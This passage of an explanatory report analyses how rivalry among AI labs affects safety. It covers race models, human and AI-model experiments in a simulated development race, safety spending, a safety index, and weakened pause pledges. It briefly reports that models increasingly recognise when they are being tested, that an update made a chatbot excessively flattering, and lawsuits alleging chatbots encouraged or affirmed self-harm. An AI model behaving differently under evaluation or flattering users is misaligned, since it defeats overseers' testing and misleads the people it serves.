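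These three models also assume that delay is beneficial. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, slower development would only prolong their exposure to dangerous AI models, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The labs in these models also don't adjust their speed as they watch one another's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust, and finds that a high enough risk can make them hold back.

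The effect of adding labs depends most on how much hazard each lab is assumed to create. Gan's main scenario assumes that each lab becomes less dangerous as others join, so that the industry as a whole is equally dangerous at a given speed, however many labs there are. This isolates the effect of the labs' incentives, but it is hard to see why a new competitor would make the existing labs safer.

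Gan therefore also tried a fixed hazard for each lab. The hurdle is then 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five, so beyond three labs each one races slightly less hard. Total risk still rises throughout Gan's calculations, which run from one lab to five, because more labs can cause an accident. Gan's other results imply a risk of roughly 56% with two labs, 75% with three and 87% with five.

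### When two rivals are the worst number

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) found that additional rivals can make each lab more careful. Polborn later co-wrote the model with the critical number of labs, so the two results share an author.

In the earlier model, each lab decides how much to restrict its technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger, but past an unknown limit it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the most reckless lab, since one lab is enough to cross the limit. A single developer would be fairly cautious, but adding a second creates competition that makes both reckless. As more labs join, however, a small increase in strength becomes less likely to decide who wins, while the loss from a catastrophe stays almost as large because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players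 die".

The probability of catastrophe in Polborn's numerical example is:

P = 1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + v/N)/(αv)])

Here v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. For v = 0.1 and α = 30, the probability is 42% with two labs, 32% with five and 21% with ten. For α = 3, it falls from 6.7% with two labs to 2.6% with ten.

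The result holds only if no lab values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. It also describes the safest equilibrium, which the labs may not reach. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium too, because when no lab restricts its technology, none can reduce the danger by being careful alone.

A newcomer's desire to win can also matter more than the number of labs, because the lab that most wants to win determines how reckless all of them are. For example, when α = 3, two labs with v = 0.1 face a risk of 6.7%. If a third lab with v = 0.5 joins, the risk rises to 22%.

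Polborn and *Racing to the Precipice* reach opposite conclusions mainly because they treat a lab's own carelessness differently. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lab's carelessness matters only if that lab wins. Each new rival makes winning less likely, so each lab has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's model, a reckless lab endangers itself whether it wins or loses. The same is true in Gan's calculation with a fixed hazard, and there too each lab races less hard once there are more than three labs.

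The two models still differ on total risk. In Polborn's model, all labs face the same unknown limit, so ten labs that go equally far are no more dangerous than one. In Gan's calculation with a fixed hazard, every lab adds its own chance of an accident. Real labs probably fall in between. They train similar models in similar ways and may share blind spots, but a security failure at one lab does not depend on a failure at another. Another frontier lab therefore probably adds some risk even if it doesn't make the others more reckless.

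Competition can also cause too much caution, at least from the companies' point of view. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can either deploy a new AI system immediately or test it first. The first to deploy wins a larger share of the market. If the chance that the system is unsafe is fairly low, both may deploy too early. If it is higher, each may wait for the other to go first and reveal the problems, even when their joint profits would be greater if both deployed. At a still higher risk, neither deploys early, with or without competition. Firms in the model can withdraw an unsafe system, so the model fits a faulty product better than a catastrophe that nobody survives.

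### What if the labs share resources?

In their study of fragmentation, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that labs share a fixed pool of resources, so a fifth lab must take its chips, researchers and money from the other four. Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own compute, which increases the total.

A fixed pool of resources is a reasonable approximation over a few months, when the supply of chips and experienced researchers is limited. It fits less well over several years, because a new lab can attract investment that pays for more data centres. AGI would then arrive sooner than if the labs had divided the existing resources. Whether it would also be more dangerous depends on the number of labs, because extra resources improve safety only when there are fewer labs than the critical number.

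The labs within a camp do share some resources. Google and SpaceX, for example, divide their chips between their own AI models and Anthropic's. Two labs that depend on the same chips cannot both expand as freely as the labs in Gan's model, but sharing chips doesn't weaken their incentive to race, because they still compete for the same customers.

If one owner controlled the speed of both labs and received the profits of both, the labs' incentives would change and they would count as one competitor. In Gan's main scenario, going from four labs to three lowers the hurdle from 10.6% to 8.3% and the probability of catastrophe from 81% to 75%. Microsoft's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic do not have this effect because Microsoft controls neither lab.

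Even a full merger might not reduce the risk that much. Gan's comparison of four labs with three removes the fourth lab's compute, but a merged company would keep it. By Gan's formula, a lab that doubled its compute and still spent half of it on research would complete the takeoff period in about 14 months instead of 18, slightly faster than four separate labs. A merged company might spend less on research because it had fewer rivals, or combine its two safety teams, but it could also go faster than either lab could alone.

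## What do people and AI models do in simulated development races?

Game theory predicts what labs would do if each one worked out its best move. Two studies from July and August 2026 tested what players actually do in a small simulated race, the first with people and the second with AI language models. Both studies used a game based on the theoretical race in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), and Han co-wrote both studies.

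### The rules, and a race played by hand

Two players each run a company. In every round, each chooses at the same time between Safe development, which moves the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round, for an average of nine. The player who has gone further wins 100 units, and tied players get 50 each.

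Players also earn a little in each round:

| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end, the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. In a tie, both players face this risk. Its probability depends on how often the player chose Unsafe:

setback risk = maximum risk × (Unsafe choices ÷ rounds played)

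The loser keeps its round earnings, however often it chose Unsafe. Here is a five-round race between players A and B with a maximum risk of 60%:

| Round | A's choice | B's choice | A's total steps | B's total steps | A's earnings so far | B's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Safe | Safe | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
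| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

A wins and has 108.4 units, but chose Unsafe in three of the five rounds and so has a 36% chance of losing them all. A's average payoff is therefore 69.4 units. B ends with 6.6 units and no risk. If A had chosen Safe in the last round, the race would have ended in a tie, and A would have had 57 units with a 24% risk of losing them, for an average payoff of 43.3.

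A tiny lead wins the prize. A player who chooses Unsafe just once in a nine-round race, against a rival who always plays Safe, wins 110.4 units with only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 units. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 61 units when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%.

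### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 finished. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants received £2 for taking part and another £2 for every 100 units they earned. Before the race, they each chose one of six gambles, which measured their willingness to take risks.

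From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, or their prediction that people who liked risky gambles would play the race differently.

The higher rate at 10% is hard to interpret. The researchers added that version after seeing how people played the first two, and it drew a different group of participants. South Africans made up 69% of the players at 10% but only 23% at 60%. Once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

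The rival's previous move better predicted what a player would do. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival chose Unsafe as after the rival chose Safe, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Some of this may only reflect that certain pairs were more reckless than others throughout. Among players who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 90% before adjusting for such differences and by a third afterward. The smaller effect fell just short of statistical significance.

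The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each additional step behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and only when the analysis included each player's first move. After a player had chosen Unsafe, however, those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. One possible reason is that Unsafe choices put people in the lead, so the leaders include many habitual risk-takers. The researchers had not planned the analyses of rivals' moves and race position in advance, and they caution that the results show associations and do not prove cause.

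To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies:

- Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change.
- Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's previous move.

In the model, players tend to imitate strategies that earn more, and occasionally switch at random. If they reliably imitate success, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe never does well, because a rival can beat it with a single Unsafe move.

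This version of the model predicts Unsafe rates of about 99%, 98% and 2%, which are far from the human figures. The model comes closer if players imitate unreliably, copying someone who earned 50 units more only 62% of the time. It then reproduces the higher rate at 10% and the small difference between the other two. But the researchers chose the strength of imitation to fit the results, so these strategies could produce the pattern, but people may not have used them.

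### How AI models played

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Five of the seven are small, cheap versions, although the paper's subtitle calls them frontier models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and Google's three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. The rates for the other four models were 54% (GPT-5.4-nano), 33% (Claude Opus 5), 22% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 17% (GPT-5-nano).

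The table shows how often the human participants and five of the models chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

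Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk. This is close to the best joint policy, though that doesn't show that the model worked the policy out. Two players earn slightly more if both choose Unsafe at 10% risk, and far more if both avoid it at 90%.

People varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven patterns of play and found people in all eleven. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

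Models play other games in a similarly extreme way. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested eleven models on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. People typically cooperate 20% to 50% of the time. Every model either cooperated far more than that or never cooperated.

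A model's choices also depended heavily on its instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive was cautious and others that the executive loved risk. Switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk, measured before the game, had almost no connection with how they played. If a company let an AI model make such decisions, the person who wrote its instructions might influence them more than the state of the race would.

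It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because the detailed test used an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is small and old. That model correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may well do better, but a model can make a sensible-looking choice without keeping track of the race.

### Races with three to five players

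Pham and colleagues ran larger races with only two models, each playing against copies of itself.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% Unsafe | 22% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of players grew. GPT-5.4-nano chose it far more often with three players than with two, but the two-player races were not a matched comparison, and GPT-5-nano showed no such jump.

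Adding players also changed the payoffs. When everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 unit per round in a two-player race, a third of a unit with three players and nothing with four, and loses 0.2 units with five. A change in behaviour could therefore come from the lower earnings as easily as from the extra rivals, so these races cannot settle theorists' disagreement over whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

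The effect of falling behind was no clearer for GPT-5-nano. Without a description of its executive, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When told that the executive loved risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. As with people, the leaders may simply have been the players that had already taken more risks.

### What carries over to companies

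The largest difference from the real situation is that a setback in the game hurts only the player that caused it, whereas a lab could not escape a global catastrophe by finishing second. In the game, finishing second can therefore be better than winning. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and a Conditionally Safe player meets one who always chooses Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the Conditionally Safe player stays half a step behind, loses the race and keeps 16.6 units. The winner has 118.4 units but only a 10% chance of keeping them, which gives an expected value of 11.8 units.

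People respond to the level of risk in some games where they share the danger. In one, six people each receive €40 and can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund falls short of €120, they may all lose whatever they have left. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a successful group's money in that experiment paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

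Huynh and colleagues had five AI models play this game. Four contributed about a fair share at every level of risk above zero. One of the four was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had chosen Unsafe in most rounds of the race. The same model can therefore look reckless in one game and cooperative in another, so neither result shows a general attitude to safety. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but when a Qwen model replaced one of them, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen model tended to stop contributing in the last round.

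AI companies face both a prize for getting ahead, which the shared-fund game lacks, and the risk of a shared disaster, which the race lacks. Because coming second would not protect them from that disaster, they might be more careful than the players in the race, but the hazard externality in Gan's model could make them less careful.

The participants were also ordinary people, with an average age of 28, who made decisions alone. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on people closer to the industry. It reviews 43 role-playing games in which teams represented governments and technology companies. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance. The companies usually ended up racing each other. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally.

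That fits the worry about racing, but the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. They also ran the games, judged the outcomes and later wrote the study. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so the findings rest partly on memory.

Small stakes are a less serious objection. The main prize was worth only £2, but professionals competing for large rewards also take risks to catch up. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that those just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. An earlier paper on weightlifters, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, found that risk-taking increased from first place to sixth and then fell. If labs behave similarly, close followers would be the most reckless, while those far behind might play safe. But a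 weightlifter who attempts too much weight usually loses only a place in the ranking, while an AI company could lose its whole business or harm people outside it.

The tendency to copy a rival's last move is the finding most likely to apply to companies, since it does not depend on the size of the prize. However, players in the experiment saw each other's choices after every round, along with how much risk each had accumulated. A lab can see when a rival releases a model but often cannot see which tests it skipped. It might then mistake a fast, careful rival for a reckless one and cut its own precautions. Better information would correct that mistake, but it could also lead the lab to copy a rival that really was reckless. Decisions by companies that have actually fallen behind are better evidence of how companies respond than either experiment.

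## Has rivalry reduced the companies' investment in safety?

The leading labs do not publish how much they spend on safety, so nobody outside them can say whether rivalry has reduced the total. However, several labs have weakened promises to slow down or stop, and some gave competition as a reason.

### What outsiders can measure

Safety investment consists of money, staff, compute and time. The most useful figure might be the share of a lab's compute that goes to safety research. Gan's model uses an assumed share of 5%. In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

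Even an accurate figure for safety's share of a lab's compute would not, on its own, show whether the lab had increased or reduced its investment in safety. If a lab cuts safety from 10% to 5% of its compute while its total compute grows 2.5-fold, it uses 25% more compute for safety than before. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much more dangerous its models have become.

Figures for safety staff are scarce. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), companies could state how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only the Chinese lab Zhipu (Z.ai) gave a number, "10+". OpenAI instead listed eight areas of work, and Anthropic and Meta named their teams.

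Testing time is slightly better documented. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In the survey, two companies said the longest continuous access they gave an outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI also said that many of its own staff had begun using its model before outside testing ended.

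The length of a review is an unreliable measure of its thoroughness. A review can be shorter and still thorough if software runs more of the tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so even a long review can miss a great deal.

Published research is the only one of these measures with several years of figures. The Future of Life Institute counted papers and similar work on extreme risks, including research on how models work internally and tests for dangerous abilities. It left out papers on making models more capable.

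| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

At the pace of the first five months, the leading labs would release about 58 safety publications in 2026, so rivalry has not stopped them from publishing safety research. Google DeepMind's output fell between 2023 and 2025, as we would expect if rivalry reduced safety work, but Anthropic's nearly tripled under the same competition.

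The labs' compute has grown much faster than this output, so safety research could still be a shrinking share of their work. Minor and major papers also count equally. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the list up to July 2025 and the institute extended it, so some of the change since then may come from different judgements about what to include.

Some companies also pay for safety research outside their own labs. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund that the UK AI Security Institute had set up for independent research. That is 6% of what the example training run described earlier would cost ($125 million). The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has promised at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, but that sum also covers health research and other causes.

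### What the Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and the survey, which five companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas.

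Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They judged each company against a fixed standard rather than against its rivals, and each chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
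|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
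| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

The letter grades make small differences look large. OpenAI has dropped from C+ to C since the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 below the 2.3 points for a C+, and the full report still lists it as a C+ in one passage. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct.

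A larger problem is that the index mostly measures what companies disclose. The institute cannot check their claims and acknowledges it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor safety. A lab that does careful work in private would score badly, and one that publishes impressive documents but ignores them could score well.

The choice of graders matters too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That objection is fair for some indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, which an open-weight developer could write as easily as a closed one.

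The index also cannot isolate the effect of rivalry, because all nine companies have rivals. The three labs with the highest scores are among those competing hardest at the frontier. Competition may therefore do little harm to safety, but the leaders also have more money and attract more scrutiny, which could explain their scores. *Racing to the Precipice* offers another explanation, since in one version of its model the weaker labs take more risks to catch up. Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth as its models improved would fit any of these explanations.

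### When companies gave competition as a reason

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how it prepares for AI abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

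Rivalry is plainly the reason for this clause, but the clause only permits weaker safeguards and doesn't require them. OpenAI would have to announce any use of it, so outsiders could find out. But the conditions are less strict than they look, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met them, and its leadership can reject the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group. Fortune (2025) reported on critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

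The danger increases if every lab adopts a similar clause. Suppose each of four labs, deciding independently, has a 90% chance of keeping a costly safeguard. If each lab also drops the safeguard when any other lab does, its chance of keeping it falls to 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Several Safety Index reviewers feared this kind of decline.

A conditional promise can also discourage recklessness, because a lab gains less by dropping a safeguard if it knows its rivals will drop theirs in response. In the simulated race described earlier, starting safely and then copying the rival did well in theory when the risk was high, but labs can rarely observe each other's safeguards.

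OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is a clearer case of a company changing its plans because of a rival. After Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. According to press reports, OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. It released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. Google's success changed OpenAI's priorities within days, but the postponed projects were commercial. The episode therefore shows that rivalry speeds up product work, but it does not show that OpenAI took people or testing time away from safety.

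Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The third version, adopted that month, replaced this commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cited the difficulty of measuring danger, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

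Anthropic lost a constraint on its future conduct, but that did not by itself reduce its spending on safety. The same policy promised outside reviews of its risk reports and more monitoring of AI development inside the company. A company can also slow down without promising to, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run in November. But a binding promise matters most when stopping would be very expensive, because a company that has only agreed to consider pausing is least likely to do it then.

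Anthropic's argument resembles Gan's result that one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, although in Gan's model slowing down alone still lowers the risk considerably. The argument for dropping the pledge is stronger if Anthropic would lose its influence over rivals and governments by pausing, or if rivals would speed up in response. It is weaker if a visible pause by a leading lab would make a common rule more likely.

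Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from earlier commitments to pause, according to the reviewers. Since four companies moved in the same direction, a shared pressure is a more plausible explanation than one company changing its mind. Rivalry is an obvious candidate, but the companies may also have made these promises when the thresholds seemed far away, then found them harder to keep as their models approached those thresholds.

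In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the February decision. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including both safety researchers and people who want faster AI development. The statement is compatible with Anthropic's first place in the index, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still not careful enough. However, it is a judgement on Anthropic's strategy and doesn't measure what the company spends on safety.

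### Can competition improve safety?

Anthropic's leaders have long argued for a "race to the top". If a lab gains customers, recruits or public trust by adopting a good safety practice, its rivals have a reason to adopt it too. A safety-minded company could then do more good by competing at the frontier than by staying out.

Business customers have reasons to prefer safer models. A bank cannot use a chatbot that reveals clients' data, and in Mozilla's survey of open models, security, privacy or compliance was among the difficulties developers reported most often. Lawsuits add to the pressure. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm. Such cases are expensive and embarrassing even when a company wins. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

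Liability works much less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $380 billion could cause $10 trillion in damage, and a precaution would reduce the chance of that by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $100 billion to society, but at most $3.8 billion to the company's owners. If it cost $5 billion, they would reject it even if the courts worked perfectly.

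Concern for reputation can discourage some harms that liability doesn't cover. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to offset commercial pressure by making companies' practices easy to compare. Tegmark told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half of them now answer the survey after showing little interest at first. He has a stake in the index's success, however, and xAI stopped answering in 2026. Answering a survey also demands much less of a company than delaying a model.

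Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Several companies also added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

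Safety frameworks spread partly because companies imitated their competitors and partly because governments pressed for them. Companies promised to write them at a government summit in Seoul in 2024, and five published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fitted the new rules in California and Europe (OpenAI, 2026). Many of the companies that adopted frameworks later retreated from their commitments to pause.

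Other practices have hardly spread. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm. Four of the nine had published no research on extreme risks.

Looser standards have also spread between companies, as with military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications, then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Whether this made the world less safe is a political question, but one company's ban did not persuade the others to keep theirs.

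*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the strength of protections against misuse also varies widely between leading models. The group proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. This suggests that frontier labs can afford them, so cost alone cannot explain why some lack them. More likely, too few customers choose a model for its resistance to criminals, since the victims are usually other people.

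### Why a chatbot's buyers may invest more than its maker

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a lab that sells its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the paper's basic economic model, the lab does not pay for such accidents.

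The lab chooses how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business decides how much training to add for its own purposes, and finally they compete for customers. A business's cost per unit sold is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety data the business adds, and n is the amount the lab uses, counting the safety the model started with. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the lab's general data suit a particular business less well than the business's own data. The cost a would remain even with perfect training. b measures how expensive accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data prevent them.

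Each further unit of data costs a business λ. It keeps adding data until the last unit saves exactly that much, which happens when:

k + n^ρ = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

When competition is present, a business that lowers its cost per unit gains more profit than the industry as a whole does, because it takes customers from its rivals. It doesn't take their losses into account, so it invests more in safety than the businesses and the lab would choose if they maximised their joint profit.

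This does not mean that more competitors make each product safer. The table shows the safety level, calculated from the paper's formulas, for β = 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). The level two competing businesses would choose is set at 100.

| Number of businesses | Level they choose | Level that maximises joint profit | Level that maximises profit and consumers' benefit together |
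|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

With more businesses, the chosen safety level falls because each business sells less and so has less to gain from preventing accidents. The gap between the chosen level and the most profitable level still widens. The chosen level exceeds the one that is best for companies and consumers together only when there are ten businesses. That benchmark is probably too low, since it leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers.

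The lab has the opposite problem, because its safety training helps every business that uses the model but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it has half of the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and has ρ = 0.5, and the businesses still add some data of their own. It then uses only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit. All the businesses would gain if they paid the lab to do more, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for its competitors' safety.

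When the lab invests more in safety, the businesses at first cut their own training by an equivalent amount. This lowers the cost of making the products safe, but the products don't become safer until the lab does so much that the businesses stop adding anything. A legal safety minimum for the finished products would make them safer if it exceeded the level businesses already choose. If it were too strict, businesses might stop using the model, or the lab might leave the market.

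Tsoy's results concern ordinary failures such as toxic language and bad advice, not catastrophes. The main model also has only one lab, so it cannot show how rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic affects either company's safety spending. It does show why competition among a lab's customers is a poor substitute for safety work at the lab. A travel agency can teach a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it has neither the means nor a commercial reason to check whether the underlying AI model would help someone make a weapon.

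### Which safety work competition supports

Competition gives labs good reasons to pay for safety work that customers notice, such as making models more reliable, protecting private data and preventing answers that could lead to bad press or lawsuits. Much of this work improves the product, so a lab can charge for it. Competition also encourages labs to produce tests and reports they can show to large customers or regulators, although a lab may then put more effort into documenting its precautions than into the precautions themselves.

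Safety work that delays a release does much worse under competition, because the lab bears the whole burden of the delay and gets only part of the benefit. The same applies to precautions before staff use a new model, which customers never see, and to any promise to stop at a certain level of danger. The top three labs' letter grades fit this pattern, averaging about 2.9 points for information sharing, 2.2 for current harms and 1.2 for existential safety. But existential safety is also the hardest of the three problems, so a lab without rivals might get a poor grade too.

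Profit alone does not easily explain why companies publish basic safety research. Rivals can read the papers for free, yet the three leading labs account for 114 of the 127 publications in the Future of Life Institute's count. Publishing helps a lab recruit researchers and gain a reputation for responsibility, and many of its employees care about safety. Those motives can survive intense competition, but they are more likely to produce research on making models safer than to give companies time to apply it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the institute's graders, told the institute that good safety work continues in the industry while the race in capabilities has become more extreme.

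## Can rival companies slow down together?

Safety research needs time as well as money. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American labs said publicly that they wanted more time, although they were still competing for the same customers. They could slow down together only if each expected the others to do the same, and any agreement would have to comply with competition law.

### The call to pace the frontier

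Three months earlier, in June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, had proposed a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or briefly pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). They feared that AI would soon design its own successors without human help, which they called full recursive self-improvement. The Daily Caller News Foundation quoted a passage in which Anthropic said it expected to slow down if it could verify that others had done so too.

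The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* followed in late July, and 1,386 people had signed it by mid-September. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

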